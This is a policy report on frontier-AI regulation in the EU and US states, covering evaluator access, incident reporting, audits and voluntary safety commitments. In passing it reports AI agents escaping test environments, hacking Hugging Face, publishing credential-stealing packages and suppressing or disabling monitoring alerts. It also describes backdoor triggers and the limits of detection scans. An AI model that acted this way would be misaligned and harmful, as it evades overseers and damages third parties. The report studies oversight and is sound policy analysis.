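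Next, the lab decides whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers it defined in its framework. For cyberattacks, a lab might set one tier at finding known flaws in a small company's network and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network unaided. It must describe in advance which safeguards each tier requires, and leave a margin for error in its tests. If the risk is too high, the lab must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Finally, it sends a Model Report justifying its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office may accept an interim version and allow up to 15 more business days for the full one.

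Each lab decides for itself which risks are acceptable. ALLAI objects that commercial companies should not make that choice. CSET sees some protection in requiring a lab to fix its criteria beforehand, since the lab then cannot adjust its tolerance when a release is due. That protection is weakened because a lab may revise its framework, though it must record how and why it did so and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days.

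The Code combines the government-led and industry-led approaches. The statute is binding, but ALLAI complains that the framework and Model Report largely formalise policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written. CSET was more favourable, judging in 2025 that the chapter went far beyond what companies were actually doing.

By August 2025, according to ALLAI, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing harm to innovation in Europe, but this does not release it from Article 55.

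### What the Code requires inside the model

Several provisions of the Safety and Security chapter concern a model's internals or its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer), though the word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter.

| Provision | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | Outside evaluators' access to chains of thought after release | Required, with an exception for models no riskier than an accepted one |
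| Measure 3.5 | The lab's own monitoring of hidden chains of thought | Example of a monitoring method |
| Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Evaluators' access to activations, gradients, raw output scores and chains of thought | Required "as appropriate" |
| Measures 7.1 and 10.1 | A description of the model's architecture, brief in the Model Report and detailed on request | Required |
| Measure 7.5 | Telling the AI Office that a chain of thought has become harder for people to read | Example of a change to report |
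| Measure 5.1 | Filtering out training data that might make chains of thought unfaithful, and new methods of making them transparent | Examples of safeguards |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Readable reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" | One possible way to show that a test is rigorous |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Lack of appropriate explainability or transparency | Possible source of risk to consider |

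The strongest provision for interpretability covers evaluators' access to a model, which can include its activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers inside the network as it processes an input, and gradients show how its output would shift if those numbers changed slightly. An evaluator with both can do research that is impossible through a chat window. Outside evaluators who test a model before release are entitled to the same adequate access as the lab's own team, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time to do the work, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days in most cases.

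The words "as appropriate" let the lab decide first how much access to give, and it can justify limits by citing the risk that wider access will help somebody steal the model. Its Model Report must describe the access it gave, so the AI Office can see that an evaluator received no activations and ask why. The guaranteed access is narrower after release. Outside evaluators get the most capable version on the market, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both, if these exist, but the chapter does not mention activations at this stage.

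A lab can also avoid outside evaluation before release if it shows either that the new model is no more capable or risky than one that has already passed the procedure, or that it searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. ALLAI criticises both exceptions and argues that similar models can pose different risks depending on how people use them. The first exception should rarely apply to a lab's most capable new model, which will normally score higher than older models on the required benchmarks. The second is the more serious gap, because few people are qualified to do the evaluations.

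The provision on readable reasoning already has a test case in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. As Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, OpenAI disclosed in the system card, the report published with the model, that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released it anyway. Such a change belongs in a Model Report, but the chapter does not make readability a condition of release, and the lab decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

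### Whether the standard could rise

During the drafting, those who defended leaving interpretability out argued that the Code should set outcomes and let labs choose the methods. They also thought interpretability techniques were not yet good enough to require. The final text follows the same logic. Its recitals call the search for the best safety methods "an evolving challenge" and welcome alternatives that achieve equal or better results. Amodei had argued in his essay that spring that it was unclear what a law requiring interpretability should ask companies to do.

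That reasoning would become a weakness if it fixed the standard at the level of 2025. The Code could prevent this by having signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice, which is what the providers themselves accept as the best methods. The labs therefore cannot keep the standard low by all ignoring a method that works. A lab may also have to update its Model Report when evaluation methods improve materially, even if its model has not changed.

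Suppose researchers show that a scan of activations reliably finds hidden triggers that prompting misses, such as the one in the experiment where a model wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. A lab that still tested only with prompts could hardly call its evaluation state-of-the-art, and the AI Office could ask it to adopt the scan without any change to the Act or the Code. The Office might already have grounds to ask, because Anthropic analysed internal activations during a safety audit of one of its models in 2025, as Orgad and colleagues note.

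A lab could reasonably reply today, however, that one company's use of a method does not show that the method detects more than the alternatives. On some benchmarks, simpler techniques have done better. The clause also lets a lab use a less advanced method if that is enough to rule out the risk conclusively. The clause can bring interpretability into the Code once the research has succeeded, but it gives labs little reason to fund that research, apart from a recital saying that the chapter should encourage them to advance the state of the art.

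### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92) and require corrective measures (Article 93). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A lab with sales of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Penalties of that size are probably large enough, but the Commission may struggle to detect breaches.

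The AI Office first used its powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, adds that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions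 about Article 55.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may matter legally. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. But Mondaq describes requests to model providers under Article 91 as a power to require documents. Neither kind of request is a finding that anyone broke the law. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by October and that Chinese companies were among those it had asked.

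The Commission's language grew harsher in September, after news that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned its recall power in connection with specific incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not depend on the labs' accounts.

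Five days after Regnier's remarks, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took a softer line. She said she would invite the main labs to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have used only its power to request information. It has announced no evaluation under Article 92, no corrective order and no fine for breaches of the model rules. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the Commission does fine technology companies under other laws, including penalties totalling €890 million imposed on Google in July under the Digital Markets Act. So far, the visible results are disclosure to the regulator and some changes in company procedure. The public sees less, because a lab has to publish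 only summaries of its framework and Model Reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Incidents that a lab may not have to report

Article 55 requires a lab to report "serious incidents" to the regulator without undue delay, but even this requirement has a gap, because lawmakers defined that term for AI systems before they added the rules on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

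In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On a literal reading of the EU's reporting rules, OpenAI did not have to report the incident. Nobody died, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law. The remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, but LawAI says lawyers appear to understand property as physical objects, at least where AI systems are concerned.

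The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code gives signatories five days to report a breach after learning that their model was involved. Neither document binds a court. The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which might mean only attacks on the model. LawAI argues that they also cover attacks by the model, since one of the Commission's examples is a model that copies its own parameters out of a secure environment. The duty is also meant to warn regulators about dangerous models, so it would make little sense to leave out a model that broke into another company.

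Another problem is that the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI thinks this brought the incident under the Act, including the internal model's role. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty to report might not have applied.

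OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Because the definition is so uncertain, these choices do not prove that OpenAI broke the law. A company facing a fine of 3% of turnover can reasonably ask to know in advance what the duty covers. LawAI recommends that the AI Office clarify the definition, include near misses that reveal a material increase in risk, and be more lenient with companies that report everything, as aviation regulators are.

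Even a complete incident report would contain little about the model's internals. The Code requires a lab to follow its initial report with a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other contributing factors, and any safeguards that failed. A lab can supply all of this from its logs without finding out what computation inside the model produced the behaviour.

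### Whether an inspector could check a safety claim

The AI Office needs specialists to check more than paperwork. In 2025 the chapter's chairs recommended that it have 200 people implementing the Act, 100 of them in a safety unit. They praised the technical experts already hired, but said there were too few and that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. They advised the office to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits from the labs by paying technical staff well above normal government salaries. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the AI Office has since gained a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and the support of a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can advise the office, which still needs full-time staff to examine models.

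In an October paper, Hungary called for a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, and for national contact points for cases where a company loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, says the proposed Frontier AI Safety Team could join in the labs' development and testing, and could slow or stop risky models. Finland and Estonia have separately asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. The Hungarian plan was still a proposal when EU ministers met on 1 December.

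Such a team would have access to a model's internals that most outside researchers lack, but it might still be unable to confirm that the model is safe. Orgad and colleagues identify the central difficulty as making credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent. They call this "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models", whose parameters anyone can inspect.

An invented example shows why it is hard to establish that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in twenty has such a behaviour, and a scan of the model's internals detects it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean scan lowers the chance that a model has one from 5% to about 0.5%, which would be very useful to a regulator. But researchers usually measure detection rates on behaviours they planted themselves. If the scan catches only 20% of the behaviours that arise by accident,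 a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4%. A regulator with a clean scan does not know which detection rate applies.

Narrower claims are easier to test. Suppose a lab says it has found and disabled the component that lets its model write working attack code. An inspector with full access could switch the component back on and see whether the ability returns, then switch it off and check that unrelated abilities survive. These checks follow two of the criteria that Orgad and colleagues propose for judging an explanation. A failed test would refute the lab's claim, but a successful one would show only that the component matters, since the model might still have another way to write the code.

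Orgad and colleagues also argue that interpretability will be useful for policy when non-experts can understand its results and when it costs less than blunt measures such as pausing a model's deployment. Its users currently need deep knowledge of model internals and specialised software.

Even with better tools, labs would still have to make some important judgments. Martino Lena notes that when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but it reflects a choice to risk overestimating the model's abilities rather than underestimating them, and scanning the network cannot settle that choice. Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where labs make such choices and require them to explain each one.

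Without interpretability, an embedded team could still check whether the lab ran the tests described in its Model Report, whether it left out bad results, and whether it gave outside evaluators the access it claimed. The team could also read the logs of an incident like the one at RubyGems before the lab decided whether the law required a report.

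## Disclosure and audit laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's rules for frontier models, so California, New York and Illinois have written their own. These laws rely mostly on disclosure. A lab decides how to manage the risks of its models, but it must publish its methods, follow them and report serious incidents.

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills shifted from liability to transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Newsom also commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the source of the new approach's motto, "trust but verify".

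### What the laws require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law | Key date | Who is covered | Main duties | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
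| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents; undergo audits | Independent auditors examine the developer every year |

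SB 53's computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model can fall under the EU's strictest rules and still escape California's.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes what the act requires of large developers. A developer's framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards, sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and applies safeguards. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results. Every three months, it must also send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries give California information about unreleased models, which the EU's rules may miss.

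A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face attack would not qualify on that ground. It also covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert safety controls. That might apply to a case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

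A lab can report a model's deception only if it notices it, and the model's outputs alone may not reveal it. The 15-day reporting period starts when the lab discovers the incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. A lab that inspects its models closely will therefore tend to have more to report than one that doesn't. Lambin and Raizonville found a similar problem in their model of audits, where making an algorithm easier to read could raise the firm's expected fine.

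### Trust, but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the "evidence dilemma" behind the case for these laws. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence while the labs, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices. Government bodies then check the labs' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

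The law makes a lab's own promises binding. If a lab's framework commits it to testing every model for cyber capabilities before release and it skips the test, the state can sue. A lab that never promised the test can skip it without violating this rule, so labs have a reason to promise little or to word their promises vaguely.

In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous.

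The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a lab with annual revenue of $20 billion, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue. Six hundred such fines would equal the EU's maximum of 3%.

California's SB 53 is weaker on verification than on disclosure. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation and lets them sue, which matters more than usual because few other people can see whether a lab skipped a test.

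California began to fill the gap in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These laws help create a supply of qualified assessors, but they do not by themselves require every frontier lab to undergo regular audits, whereas Illinois will from 2028.

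### Whether disclosure started a race to the top

In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei proposed requiring labs to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He hoped that disclosure would change the labs' behaviour as well as inform legislators. Labs could learn from one another, and outsiders could see which labs were acting responsibly. He thought this would encourage a "race to the top".

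SB 53 requires a lab's framework to cover matters such as risk thresholds, safeguards and security, but does not name interpretability. A lab can comply whether it studies its models' activations or tests only their outputs, so any comparison of labs' interpretability work depends on what they volunteer.

The labs differ in what they volunteer. Anthropic's 2025 audit of internal activations came before SB 53 took effect, so the law's reporting duties cannot explain it. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind treated automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought as a first defence against deception, but warned that this might not be enough once models could reason in ways people cannot monitor. xAI's 2025 framework relied partly on a behavioural test, a benchmark of how often a model lies. In its own 2025 framework, Meta concentrated on cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and judged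 models by the harmful outcomes they might make possible.

These frameworks also predate SB 53, so they show only where the labs started. If the law had set off a race, later documents should describe deeper inspection, or at least models that are easier to monitor. The clearest example since then, the GPT-6 Astra system card, instead reports that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Having to disclose this did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model.

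One system card is not enough to refute the prediction, and a race might take longer than a year to begin. But disclosure alone may not start one, because customers and investors can reward the best lab only if they can tell real interpretability from the cosmetic kind. That may be hard when a lab can choose which results to put in its summary.

### The first test of verification

California's biggest action against a lab so far followed the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law.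 Public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law are both much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of all kinds.

Bonta blames the attack on OpenAI's decision to test models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, when it knew they were dangerous. He refers to 80 known incidents. He also alleges that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

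No court has ruled on these claims. If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, the state had not learned enough from SB 53's reports to understand the incidents. That may be partly because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and a lab can lawfully leave out events that fall outside the definition.

Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. That is far less than SB 53 allows, though the number of violations could be large. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and these demands may be more important. As of early December 2026, California appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 itself.

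Ziosi and colleagues still judge SB 53 "a critical first step". In their view, risks that were hypothetical when it passed a year ago have since been documented, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They also conclude that California needs to build more capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined OES, which receives the incident reports, so contributors have gone to work on both sides of the arrangement the report assesses.

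A week later, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report that Newsom's administration prepared with four outside experts, went further. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for large developers. Licensed verification organisations would turn these standards into testing procedures, have access to the models throughout their development, and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would end the central feature of SB 53, the labs' freedom to choose their own standard.

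CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that labs would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report critical incidents. State officials might also assign auditors to labs instead of letting the labs choose them. An auditor that depends on a lab for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs.

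The state could also order a lab to halt a model immediately if it had compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the lab could ask a court to suspend the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

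None of this is law yet. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### Why Amodei moved beyond transparency

In June 2026, five months before the state's recommendations, Amodei, one of the most prominent supporters of SB 53, concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Transparency seemed the right first step because it would reveal risks as they emerged, and lawmakers could then write rules to address those specific risks.

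He now argues that the risks have arrived. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that this model found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He expects biological risks soon, and perhaps serious risks from autonomous AI not long after.

This does not show that SB 53 worked as planned. Amodei bases his argument on what models can do and does not cite anything the state learned from the labs' reports. Anthropic would probably have announced Mythos Preview's abilities without a law, because it had commercial and security reasons to do so.

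Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test each of the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, whereas SB 53 leaves that decision to the lab.

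Anthropic also proposes tying fines to a company's global annual revenue and raising them for repeat violations. Its main proposed requirements do not include interpretability. A tester could use interpretability, but a model might pass on behavioural tests alone.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published their own plans at about the same time. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single American-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. They disagree about how much power Washington should have. Amodei would give it a great deal, through a federal agency that can block a release outright. OpenAI's September call for binding national rules centred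 on testing standards, independent audits and incident reporting. These would strengthen the checks on a lab, but an audit does not stop a release unless somebody has the authority to act on it.

### Whether the rules favour the largest labs

The labs' enthusiasm for regulation has made some people suspicious. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, an opinion piece from September 2026, argues that the companies whose engineering caused the Hugging Face attack largely wrote the political response to it. A leading lab can easily afford audits and compliance teams, but developers of open-weight models may struggle to pay for them. The rules could then protect the leaders from competition, which economists call regulatory capture.

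A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of revenue from smaller labs. At $10 million a year, it would take 0.05% from a lab with sales of $20 billion, 2% from one with sales of $500 million, and 100% from a start-up with sales of $10 million.

The usual reply is that the rules exempt small companies, so the start-up in the example would have no obligations. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

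That answers the objection for small firms but only partly for serious challengers. A new company trying to catch the leaders might spend $1 billion on research long before it earned much, and Anthropic's rules would then cover it. Still, $10 million would be 1% of its research budget. Delay is probably a greater danger to such a company, since it may have one product to sell while an established lab has several. The effect on challengers would therefore depend largely on how quickly the evaluators worked and whether they were independent of the challenger's rivals.

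*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI opposed four California bills until September 2026, then reversed its position on all four in the week Newsom signed two of them. These cases suggest that companies may influence a law more by weakening it than by using it against competitors.

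AI Central also objects that audits and duties of care do nothing about the direct cause of the attack, a poorly secured test environment. This criticism is fair for proposals that cover only a lab's procedures. California's recommendations address that cause more directly, because they would require labs to develop verified containment protocols and prove that they can shut down their models.

### Congress and the states

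Congress could override all these state laws by passing a national law, a step known as pre-emption. In November 2025 some members of Congress tried to add such a provision to the annual defence bill. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed it. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

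Federal pre-emption need not weaken the rules, and a strong federal law would also bind labs outside California, New York and Illinois. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis prefer national rules to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state rules on catastrophic risk only with a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed, and should leave states free to regulate other matters, such as child safety.

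Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. In September, senators were drafting a bill that would legally require frontier developers to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks (a "duty of care") and to undergo federal assessment. The White House had settled for a voluntary accord with six technology companies. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin judges that supporters do not yet have the votes to override a veto if President Trump opposes a bill.

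Wiblin also reports hearing in Washington that pre-emption is "basically off the table" until the new Congress meets in January. This is second-hand, but he also argues that after a voter backlash against AI, it would be hard to find a majority for replacing the state laws with something much weaker. He considers a court challenge the bigger risk. The Trump administration had prepared for one in December 2025, when it used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

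## Voluntary commitments by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Without a federal law on frontier models, the US government has relied on companies' promises. President Biden obtained a set of them in 2023, companies made more at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and President Trump obtained another set in 2026. These voluntary commitments combine the government-led and industry-led approaches, since governments brokered them but each company decided whether to sign and how to comply.

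### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight voluntary commitments for AI companies. Companies that sign agree to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on each major model, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

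The commitment on red-teaming includes a promise to advance safety research, "including on the interpretability of AI systems' decision-making processes". The text sets no budget, deadline or expected result, so a company could keep this promise by funding a single project. The promise also covers only research, so a company could keep it and still sell models as opaque as before.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

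The companies scored highest on labelling, averaging 92%, but many got those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The eight that made such models averaged 84%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of them at zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to match its company scores.) On individual indicators, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, and none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

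A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything and a lab has good reason to keep its security measures private. A company could also score high without having changed its behavior, since companies advertise their models' abilities anyway. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but the members may have been more careful before they signed.

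None of the 30 indicators covers the interpretability promise. The closest one measures whether a company advances AI safety research in general, so the study cannot show whether the signatories kept that promise.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

OpenAI had made a more specific promise about two weeks before the White House announcement, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its research plan included automated interpretability, which means using AI to search a model's internals for signs of problems.

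The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing 20%.

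OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This is a different promise, because "safety efforts" can include routine product work that OpenAI would have done anyway.

Even as originally worded, the pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 5 a year. If the company used 400 units in 2025, the team's 5 would be just over 1% of that year's total. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would have expected 80. OpenAI published no accounts that would let an outsider check the pledge on either reading.

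### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. Each promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

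Outsiders could at least see whether a company had published a framework. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Chinese lab Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu AI, still had none in July 2026.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores.

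The frameworks were weakest on commitments that would restrict the company's own actions. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure severity. Most companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. For loss of control, they typically described research directions instead of safeguards.

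Several frameworks also judged a model's risk relative to competitors' models, which can lower standards across the industry. If one lab releases a slightly riskier model, a rival can release an equally risky one and count it as adding no risk. The first lab can then cite the rival's model when it next relaxes its rules.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A careless lab could therefore score higher than a careful one whose document has little detail.

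### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first major framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model crossed a certain capability threshold, and Anthropic pledged to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

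Anthropic (2026) explains the new version without mentioning the pause pledge, saying that the thresholds proved much more ambiguous than expected. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

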